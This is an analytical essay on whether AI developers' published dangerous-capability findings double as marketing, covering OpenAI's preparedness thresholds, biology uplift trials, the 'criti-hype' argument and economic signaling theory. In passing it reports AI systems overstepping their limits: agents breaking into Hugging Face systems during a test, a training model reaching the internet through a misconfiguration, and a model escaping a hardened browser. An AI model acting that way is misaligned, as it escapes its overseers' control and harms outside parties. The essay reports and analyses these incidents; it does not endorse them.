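# Dangerous capability findings as advertisements of model power

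## What a dangerous capability finding is and who hears it

A dangerous capability finding is a published result or judgement that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can, or might be able to, substantially help someone cause serious harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish such findings about their own models as safety information, often on the day a model goes on sale. Critics say the public also learns from these warnings how capable the model is, so they work as advertising whether or not anyone at the company intends it.

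A dangerous capability finding raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether it makes the model look more powerful and so easier to sell, and whether the company published it with that in mind. A true finding may also be excellent publicity, and a company may profit from a warning that its staff gave in earnest.

### How a developer arrives at a finding

Large developers keep written policies on which skills to test for and what to do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and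 OpenAI promises not to release one until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical threshold creates a danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

The definitions are fairly specific. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) make a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, one way a model can be Critical is if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended real systems without human guidance.

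Testing starts with automated question sets and exercises. These measure stand-ins for the dangerous skill, because testers won't have someone try to build a real weapon to see whether the model helps. OpenAI's testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can add slower work, such as expert interviews or laboratory studies. The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which weighs them with other evidence and recommends what to do. The company's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

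When the company releases a model, it publishes the tests, its reasoning and an outline of the safeguards in a system card, the document that accompanies the model. The company may leave out or summarize details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets.

The biology threshold depends on uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available. A model that recites a dangerous procedure gives no uplift to someone who could have found the same procedure in a library. Measuring uplift therefore requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is a trial of this kind, with 76 participants in the internet group and 77 in the group with large language models. Other studies are smaller and test only tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice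 Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for the written questions and 47 with scientific training and some programming for the longer coding tasks. Good answers on a screen are weak evidence of what a person could do at a laboratory bench.

OpenAI defines its biology threshold relative to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model can therefore be rated High even if a rival's model already offers everything it does, so the label does not show that OpenAI is ahead of its competitors.

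### "It can" and "we cannot rule out that it can"

In some findings, the model did the dangerous thing, or something very close to it, during a test. In others, the developer could not rule out that the model is able to. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound, because better prompting or better software around the model might draw out more skill than its testers did. On that view, a low score never proves that a model is harmless, and a middling score is even weaker evidence. Once a developer is no longer confident that the model falls below the threshold, it may make a precautionary classification, applying the stricter safeguards without having shown that the model needs them.

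Anthropic made a dangerous capability finding in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy calls for stronger protections when a model reaches a threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if it found that the model did not need them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, spoke of someone trying to synthesize "something like COVID" and said that Anthropic's modeling suggested this might be possible. He also told the magazine that Anthropic was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". That caveat, which Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail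 and Create* quotes more fully, is much less memorable than the mention of COVID.

OpenAI moved from one kind of statement to the other with Astra, its flagship model of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability. By September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI had gathered new evidence in between. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have been trained on those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Another team could in principle reproduce these results.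 "We cannot rule it out", by contrast, partly reflects the quality of the company's own tests, and a developer with weak tests would reach that position sooner.

### ChatGPT agent, from test to headline

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks such as building a spreadsheet. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology.

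The test results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) are mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, although all of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. It had the best score of any OpenAI model in the comparison on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but still fell below the median expert's score of 42%. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, picked ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial uplift for graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

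None of this showed that a novice could make a weapon. The threshold for a High classification is meaningful help to a novice. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this threshold, but was classifying it as High as a precaution. It reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small gains could take a model past it without any one of them looking important. Along with the classification, OpenAI trained the model to refuse, set automated monitors to check every conversation for biological content, and banned users who tried to get around these safeguards.

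In one experiment described in the card, OpenAI gave people without a biology background hour-long quizzes on making anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin, once with ordinary search tools and once with the agent. On abrin the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. These scores don't show that the model poses no danger, because the participants used the product with its safeguards on. The result bears on whether the safeguards worked and provides little evidence of what the model could do without them. OpenAI had also designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one.

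The next day in Fortune, Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) told readers that the High label "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. This presents the definition of the threshold as a fact about the product, though Nolan reports the company's caveat further down. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) also has an unqualified headline, but in its first sentence the model only "might" raise the risk.

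Headline writers are only partly responsible for this. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, posted that "the risk is very real" but also that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm. Specialists gave OpenAI credit for its caution. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presents the decision to classify the model without definitive evidence as a practice other developers should copy. OpenAI later used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5.

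### Other claims of danger

Two other kinds of warning often get mixed up with capability findings, and they rest on different evidence.

A capability finding describes what a model could do, while reports of misuse and misbehavior describe things that have happened. In a misuse report, a developer describes criminals or states using its models. In a misbehavior incident, the model itself exceeds its authorized limits. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) keeps the break-in separate from the evidence about Astra, which had no part in it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a smaller incident in September, in which a model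 in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet and an alarm went off within 15 minutes. Such incidents may suggest that a model is powerful, but they also suggest that the company did not have it under control, which is much less attractive to advertise.

There are also general warnings that advanced AI could escape human control or even cause human extinction. These concern the technology and its future, and usually no particular product. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek technology press, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a system fully aligned with human intentions could escape human control if it far exceeded what people can understand. No test of a current model could confirm or refute that. A reader can therefore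 accept that Astra can break a browser and still find talk of extinction overblown.

### Who is listening

People read a system card for different reasons. Customers want to know whether the model will do their work better and whether the safeguards will get in the way. Security teams want the dangerous skill itself, because their job is to find flaws. But they may be denied access to it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate defensive work. A developer can also restrict a whole model to selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

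Investors want to know whether the company is ahead of its rivals, and whether the danger will delay products or bring lawsuits. Reporters need to know what is new, and they have to fit it into a headline. Defense and intelligence agencies are interested both because an adversary could turn the model against them and because they might want to use it.

Regulators, whose role has grown, ask whether the company did what its policy and the law require. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its safety practices match California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The more such rules require, the less readers can infer about a company's motives from a published finding, since the company might have had to publish something anyway.

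### A seller that marks its own test

It is odd for a company to say that its product could help kill people, because manufacturers normally treat danger as a defect and disclose it only when required to. But with AI models, the danger and the usefulness are often the same skill. Anthropic calls AI fundamentally "dual-use" because what makes it promising for scientists also makes it attractive to people who would misuse it. Unlike a drug's side effects, which add nothing to its power to cure, a model's skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so a warning about it also describes what the customer gets. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra went on sale, opens by calling it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. The next sentence reports that it is the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The pairing doesn't prove that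 OpenAI meant the danger as a selling point, but a reader could reasonably take it as one.

The suspicion is harder to dismiss because the company that sells the model also writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. The Michael Dukakis Institute granted that OpenAI had disclosed unusually well, even against its own interest, but objected that "Critical" in the Astra announcement is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". OpenAI can also change the scale. In April 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the whole framework just as Astra approached its top level.

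This conflict of interest can push a company to understate danger as well as exaggerate it. Reporting more danger can attract attention, but it can also make a launch harder. Under the 2025 policy, a Critical finding obliged OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards, and a High finding brings filters that annoy paying customers.

SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent's abilities, and government institutes in the United States and Britain tried to bypass its safeguards before release. OpenAI used their evidence but made the final judgment itself. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still described a review that went through OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. A member of the public who doubts the result cannot simply repeat the test, because OpenAI does not sell the version of the model that answers every question.

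## The criti-hype argument, premise by premise

People who cannot repeat a company's test can still ask what the company gains by announcing the result. Critics who think it gains customers often call such warnings "criti-hype". The word originally meant something else, and the change affects what the argument can prove.

### From critics to companies

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was complaining about critics who believe a company's claims about its product and then warn everyone about the consequences. These critics think they are attacking the company, but they are also repeating its sales pitch.

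Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, a blog post by the writer Cory Doctorow, uses the word in this original sense. In a 2022 speech at Stanford University, Barack Obama had blamed "the algorithm" for the spread of conspiracy theories. Doctorow objected that Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium by claiming that their software can control what people do, and that there is little evidence for this. He noted that Procter & Gamble's sales did not fall when it stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising. When Facebook experimented on 61 million users, it got about 280,000 of them to vote by his count, less than half of one percent. Doctorow imagined Google adding "even Obama says so!" to its sales literature, since a former president who warns that algorithms control minds is endorsing the claim these companies make to advertisers.

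The historian David Brock used a related phrase, "wishful worries", for fears that assume a technology works much better than it does. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products marketed as doing things no software can do, contrasts these worries with the "actual agonies" that the real products cause. One of its examples is Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. A legislature that believed him might ban the software at protests but still let employers use it on job applicants. Manufacturers could also cite his statement as evidence that the software works.

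In these cases an outsider exaggerates and the company benefits without doing anything. By 2023 the companies' own leaders were giving the warnings, and critics made the same charge against them. Altman said that year, "We face existential risk." Brian Merchant, then a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote a piece headed "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that talk of human extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing, and two years later they published a book, *The AI Con*. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* returns to an April 2023 article by the same writer that alleged malice behind an open letter asking for a six-month halt to AI development. The letter fits the marketing argument poorly, because it was drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with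 no model to sell.

The definition of criti-hype changed along with its target. Vice's podcast page introducing Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, uses both senses within a few lines. It describes criti-hype as a gloomy habit of the site's own journalists and also as what people tell you "when they're selling something". *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for a British campaign against AI, keeps only the second sense and defines criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that promotes the power of a technology.

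In 2026 critics applied the argument to capability findings too. In the Straits Times column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Her main cybersecurity example is Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that the frightening stories in system cards may be "the best advertising money can't buy". The BBC's Thomas Germain made the charge in an article headlined "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". Bender told him that the warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Altman, whose own warnings critics often quote, has also spoken of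 "fear-based marketing".

But many of the articles published that autumn respond to a different kind of warning. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, then put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. These are individuals' forecasts about systems that do not exist yet, and an argument against them may not apply to a system card that reports what a model has already done.

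### Five premises and three versions

The full argument has five premises, but people who make it often defend different conclusions, some of which need fewer premises than others. The effect version is only the claim that warnings raise a model's perceived power. The incentive version adds that companies gain from this, and the intent version adds that they publish the warnings in order to gain.

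| Premise | Effect version | Incentive version | Intent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A warning of danger implies that the model is capable | Needed | Needed | The company must believe it |
| 2. Audiences draw that inference | Needed | Needed | The company must believe it |
| 3. Audiences pay for capability | Not needed | Needed | The company must believe it |
| 4. The gain exceeds the cost of warning | Not needed | Needed | The company must believe it |
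| 5. The company publishes for that reason | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The last column implies that the intent version can be true even if the effect version is false, since a company could publish a warning to impress people and impress nobody. But critics can rarely observe a motive. They usually infer it from what the company gains, so in practice they need the first four premises to be true as well.

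Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", which commits him to very little about motive. The Indian Express column makes the strongest claim of the three about motive, calling talk of immense wealth or existential threat "a cynical misdirection". Seymour comes closest to the incentive version. He does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but he thinks their warnings also make the case for enormous investment in their work.

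### From dangerous to worth buying

Companies with harmful products have usually played down the harm, which is some evidence that danger doesn't sell products. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing the link between smoking and cancer, and oil companies cast doubt on climate science.

The comparison with tobacco fails where customers want the dangerous skill itself, as they do in cybersecurity, because smokers don't buy cigarettes for the harm they cause. But the tobacco case does show that harm alone doesn't sell, so the first premise is weaker for some warnings than for others. A model that breaks into a stranger's website during a test has shown both skill and disobedience, and customers want only the skill. Biology is an intermediate case. A drug company may want a model that can troubleshoot virology experiments, but an insurer has no use for one and would have to reason that a model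 good at virology is probably good at insurance claims too. Extinction warnings require an even longer chain of reasoning. Serazio jokes that a technology able to end civilization should have no trouble with a few office emails. The joke works partly because the inference is so loose, since the extinction forecasts concern a model that nobody has built and the emails need one that works today.

A precautionary finding also implies less about a model's power than a demonstrated one. But the second premise is about what people conclude, and they may conclude more than the evidence supports. For example, some reporters took OpenAI's precautionary label for ChatGPT agent as proof of a dangerous capability.

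Companies can encourage this by what they omit. According to Quanta Magazine, the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, gives an alarming account of the model's behavior without mentioning the human prompts and interventions involved. The writer Yuval Noah Harari then retold the story in nearly the same form. The omission makes the model look as if it acted without help, so a safety document can fairly directly inflate the model's reputation. Still, people who retell the story may not think better of the product, and those who do may not buy it.

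The third premise is that people pay for the capability they perceive. Serazio defends it by arguing that the most valuable companies in history must be selling the most powerful technologies in history, because otherwise it's hard to say what investors are paying for. This explains why a company would want to look powerful, but it doesn't show that frightening people is a good way to do so. His own research gives some reason to doubt that it is. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the commercials he describes, AI organizes a book club, writes a child's fan letter and handles a eulogy. The companies seem to prefer reassurance when they advertise to ordinary households.

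A defender of the argument can reply that the warnings are meant to persuade investors, governments and corporate security departments, not households. That may be right, but it means that evidence about one group cannot be applied to another. Serazio himself calls AI "deeply unpopular", and a person can be convinced that a model is powerful and want less of it for that reason.

### Whether warning pays

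Alex Kantrowitz, a journalist who writes the newsletter Big Technology, argues that if the warnings are a marketing attempt, "it's a massive failure". AI is already unpopular in the United States, he says, and politicians have seized on the Anthropic researchers' statements to call for hearings and pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both need to grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public, and a pause on new data centers would make that harder.

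If correct, this objection to the fourth premise seriously weakens the incentive version of the argument, but not the effect version. Kantrowitz allows that talk of a technology that might kill everyone could make a product sound "so powerful you can't afford not to buy it". He argues only that the losses are too large for the talk to count as marketing.

His argument concerns employees who speak out about extinction, and it applies less well to a finding that the company publishes itself. The company usually also describes what it has done about the danger. Olson notes that AI companies have made their warnings more "solution-oriented". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview alongside Project Glasswing, a program in which it works with technology companies to secure their software before the model's release. People are probably less likely to call for a pause when the company that reports a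 danger also offers a remedy.

The losses are also shared more widely than the gains. If a government halts the building of data centers, every developer suffers, but only one company can have the reputation for the most formidable model. Suppose a warning brings the company that issues it $3 billion in new business and costs each of five developers, including that company, $1 billion in delays. The company gains $2 billion overall, while the industry loses $2 billion. These figures are invented, and large enough losses from delays would leave every company worse off. But Kantrowitz's argument could hold for the industry as a whole without holding for an individual company.

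A company might misjudge whether a warning will help it on balance, because attention arrives in the week of the launch, while a pause may come a year later or never. A warning that hurts the company could still have been meant as marketing, so we can infer little about motive from a bad outcome unless the company could have foreseen it. Good outcomes are also weak evidence of motive. A caption in Jacobin observes that years of extinction talk haven't hurt business, but sales might have grown because of the warnings, in spite of them, or for unrelated reasons, such as better models.

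Some critics count the political response as part of the gain. According to the account in The Indian Express, the 2023 letter was meant to persuade governments to listen to the industry's experts and let the industry regulate itself. According to Kantrowitz, politicians are now doing nearly the opposite. A critic could answer that strict rules also help large companies, because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Either claim might be true, but a critic who is ready to use whichever one fits makes the fourth premise impossible to test, since light and heavy regulation would both confirm it. To avoid this, a critic has to say beforehand which political response would count as a loss for the company.

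### What the company had in mind

The founders of several AI companies were worried about AI before they had anything to sell. Jacobin magazine acknowledges that fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. It cites a remark from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* by Elon Musk, an early backer, that climate change is not going to kill everyone but AI could. Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic, made similar claims. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave an interview about risks from AI, which *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists among its sources. An interview from 2011 is hard to explain as advertising for a chatbot released in 2022.

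The history makes it very unlikely that executives invented the danger to sell the product, which is the crudest form of the intent version. It is weaker evidence against subtler forms.

A company without a product still needs investors and recruits, and the danger of AI gave these companies a reason to exist. As Seymour describes the reasoning, if conscientious people don't build the technology with proper constraints, worse people will build it without those constraints. A founder who believes this will say it sincerely to donors, and saying it will also raise money.

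A company that sincerely believes a danger is real must also decide how to present it. Olson points out that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with a "slick video" as well as a blog post. The engineers who ran the tests may have wanted to warn people, while whoever commissioned the video wanted attention for the company. "The company published it for that reason" could then be true of the video and false of the system card, because people in the same company can have different motives.

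Cal Newport, a computer scientist, takes the point about choice further in *Dear AI Companies*, where he calls the industry's habit "doom trolling" and says that it is "a choice" rather than a necessary warning. He wants AI companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain what their tools are good for and justify the cost. This is reasonable advice about speeches on the end of humanity, which nobody is obliged to give, but it is much less reasonable for test results. A company that discovered its model could break into well-defended systems and said nothing would deserve a far worse accusation than seeking publicity. Quanta Magazine's observation that companies volunteer their system cards is also somewhat weaker now that governments have started to write rules for this kind of reporting.

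The incentive version does not require anyone to scheme either. If investors favored developers who talk about danger, developers whose founders sincerely believed in the danger would raise more money and grow faster than the others, even if none of them ever published a finding to impress anyone. After some years, the largest companies would be full of people who were sincerely worried, and their worries would have helped the business. The founders' early fears are not evidence against this explanation, since it assumes they were sincere.

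Better evidence of intent would come from inside the companies, such as a launch plan showing that a company chose a warning for its effect on sales. A pattern in what a company publicizes would also help. If a company promoted findings that made its model look strong and played down those that made it look merely unreliable, concern for safety would be a poor explanation of the difference.

### Why truth is a separate question

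None of the five premises depends on whether the finding is true. A company can gain as easily from an accurate warning as from a false one, and perhaps more easily, because customers will eventually try the model themselves. Kantrowitz writes that people who leave AI companies and speak out can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that lobby against AI, but that this doesn't invalidate what they say. Expecting new contracts doesn't invalidate a company's warning either.

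Critics first used the word "criti-hype" partly to object that a technology did not work as claimed. The algorithms did not control minds, and the software could not read emotions. When critics applied the word to AI companies, it still implied falsehood, although nothing in the new argument supports that. OpenAI's Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws in a test, and the accuracy of that result does not depend on its effect on sales.

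Anyone who thinks a finding is exaggerated therefore needs evidence about the model. Olson acknowledges that it is difficult to gauge how far the Mythos warnings veer into scaremongering "with no insight into the model itself". Bender calls the companies' claims unsubstantiated, a charge that has to be checked against each set of test results. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Even if he is right, that bears on stories in which an AI decides to kill people, but a program doesn't need goals of its own to break out of a browser when someone tells it to.

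People just as often make the reverse mistake of assuming that a true finding can't also advertise the model. Coxon wrote of his warning, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replies that the risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share offering. If Astra's flaws are genuine, people who read about them have better grounds for thinking the model powerful, so proof that a finding is true strengthens the effect version of the argument.

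Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype is a problem whether or not it is accurate, because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, spreads AI quickly through the economy and leaves the public with no say over its direction. He recommends challenging the companies' legitimacy because teaching people to spot inaccurate claims would not change these effects. This account of what warnings do for an industry could hold even if every finding were correct, but it is a poor guide to responding to a particular finding. A hospital deciding whether to patch its computers this week needs to know whether the flaws are real, regardless of who profits from the announcement.

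In the intent version of the argument, whether a finding is true is some evidence of the company's motive. A company that published a finding it knew was false must have had some motive other than protecting people. But if the finding was true and serious, the wish to warn people is enough to explain publication, and a critic who suspects advertising needs further evidence.

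## Why a warning can be believed where a boast is not

The advertising argument assumes that people think more highly of a model when its maker warns them about it. It isn't obvious that they should, since the maker profits from looking powerful and sensible listeners discount self-serving claims. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and much of their answer depends on who else would have made the same claim.

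Suppose a market has 100 AI developers, 20 with an exceptional model (strong developers) and 80 with an ordinary one (weak developers). Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they put the chance that any given developer is strong at 0.2. If every strong developer and 90% of the weak ones boast about their models, 20 of the 92 who boast are strong, so a boast raises the chance only to about 0.22. If 80% of strong developers but only 10% of weak ones warn that their model is dangerous, 16 of the 24 who warn are strong, so a warning should raise the chance to about 0.67.

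| Statement (invented figures) | Strong developers who make it | Weak developers who make it | Chance that a developer who makes it is strong | Chance that a developer who does not is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | 20 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Warning, when few weak developers warn | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Warning, when half of weak developers warn | 16 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

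The rule behind these figures is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a developer is strong start at 1 to 4. Strong developers are eight times as likely as weak ones to warn, so a warning multiplies the odds by eight, to 2 to 1. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) used the same kind of ratio to define favorable news. One piece of news is more favorable than another if it always shifts the odds further toward higher quality. News that good and bad sellers are equally likely to give is neutral, however alarming it sounds. In the invented market, a warning would become neutral once 80% of weak developers gave one.

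The last column of the table shows that when warnings are informative, the buyer's estimate of a developer that doesn't warn drops from 0.2 to 0.05. A strong developer may have to warn just to avoid looking ordinary, and weak developers have a reason to start warning too. The example assumes that most weak developers don't warn, so the theory needs an explanation of what stops them.

### Talk that costs nothing

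A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low, while the employer does not. If a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor her performance, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing by asking. Boasting about an AI model is like applying for the better-paid job, because every developer wants buyers to think its model is exceptional.

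Between these extremes, a speaker may want to exaggerate a little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker can still communicate, but only in broad categories.

Suppose that a model's true ability is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and that its developer always wants buyers to believe it is 10 points better than it is. (These figures are invented too.) If buyers trusted exact scores, every developer would add points, and buyers would soon stop trusting the scores. Now suppose that developers use only two words, "ordinary" for models below 30 and "exceptional" for the rest. Buyers will guess 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A developer whose model scores 25 would like them to believe 35. Their guess will be 20 points too low if it says "ordinary" and 30 points too high if it says "exceptional", so it tells the truth and says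 "ordinary". If developers wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no dividing line would keep them honest, and buyers would learn nothing.

Sobel and Crawford found that talk becomes more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together. The laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) support this, although participants revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts. Labels such as OpenAI's High and Critical are broad categories, and a reader might reasonably trust a coarse label more than a precise score from the same company. But a company raising money usually wants to look as capable as possible, so the amount it would like to exaggerate has no modest limit.

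A warning and a boast are both only words, but Farrell and Rabin suggest why listeners might find a warning more credible. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask questions such as "Why would she want me to think that?" A boast has an obvious selfish motive, but a warning seems to hurt the speaker, because danger attracts regulators and makes customers nervous. Listeners who can't think of a selfish motive for the warning may therefore take it at face value.

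Trust in a warning is fragile because it depends on listeners not having heard the argument that warnings are advertisements. People who already think fear helps sell AI will immediately see a selfish motive and discount the warning as they would a boast. Critics who convince the public of this argument therefore make warnings less effective as advertising.

### A cost that falls on bluffers

A company can back its words with an action that burdens it, but the burden has to be heavier for those who are bluffing. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows this with an example about education. Some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education requires *y\** in money and effort from the less productive workers, but only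 half as much from the more productive workers.

Education therefore raises anyone's pay by 1. The less productive workers will not get it if *y\** is more than 1. The more productive workers will get it if half of *y\** is less than 1, that is, if *y\** is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from a diploma.

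For a warning to separate AI developers in this way, the benefit of convincing people must exceed the cost for a strong developer and fall short of the cost for a weak one. If *B* is the benefit and *C* is the cost, the condition is:

*B*(strong) > *C*(strong) and *B*(weak) < *C*(weak)

Spence also points out that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signaling. Similarly, a developer might warn the public purely out of concern, and buyers could still correctly infer that its model is strong. The condition therefore concerns whether a warning has the effect of advertising and doesn't establish the company's motive.

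Withholding a model is the most dramatic way to back up a warning, but it costs a strong developer more than a weak one. Suppose that a reputation for having a dangerously capable model is worth $5 billion to any developer. A strong developer that withholds its model loses $8 billion in sales, while a weak one loses $1 billion, because few people would have bought its model anyway. On these invented figures, withholding leaves the strong developer $3 billion worse off and the weak one $4 billion better off. A buyer who hears that a model is too dangerous to sell might therefore well wonder whether the developer withheld it because it performed poorly.

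A strong developer can reduce the cost of withholding a model by delaying the sale for only a few months, or by selling restricted access to selected customers. The reputation gained from withholding may also be worth more to a developer that will eventually have a good product to sell. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that speakers who can publicly destroy money can sometimes communicate more than speakers who can only talk. Burning a dollar costs everyone a dollar, but those who gain more from convincing their audience may be willing to burn more. Withholding a model is a worse signal than burning money because a developer with almost nothing to sell gives up almost nothing, so withholding alone is weak evidence that a model is exceptional.

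A better signal would do the sender little harm unless the claim were false. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a state with a decisive lead in AI could convince a rival that it would not abuse that lead. Two of the four kinds of costly signal it compares are sunk costs and tying one's hands. A sender bears a sunk cost up front, whatever it does later, while tying its hands harms it only if it breaks its word. Submitting a model to outside testers is closer to tying one's hands, because it mainly harms a developer whose claim fails.

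Suppose again that the reputation is worth $5 billion, and that a developer loses $10 billion in trust if testers contradict its claim. If testers catch 80% of bluffs, a weak developer that bluffs loses $7 billion on average. A strong developer that passes 90% of the time gains $3.5 billion on average. Bluffing loses money on average as long as testers catch more than one bluff in three.

Giving partners access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can also make a warning believable. Security engineers who run the model on their own software will find out whether it discovers real flaws. But this only works if they are willing to publish a disappointing result, and a partner that values early access to the next model may prefer to keep quiet.

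Outside testing also does little to check precautionary findings, in which a developer says only that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Testers can check a claim that a model can break out of a browser by asking the model to do it. But no failed test can disprove a claim that the developer cannot rule this out, so a developer with a weak model can make this claim without much fear of exposure.

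### Facts that a buyer can check

When outsiders can check a claim, they can also learn from silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can verify after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily verify. Grossman showed that when facts are checkable and sellers cannot lie, they end up revealing everything, even without competitors.

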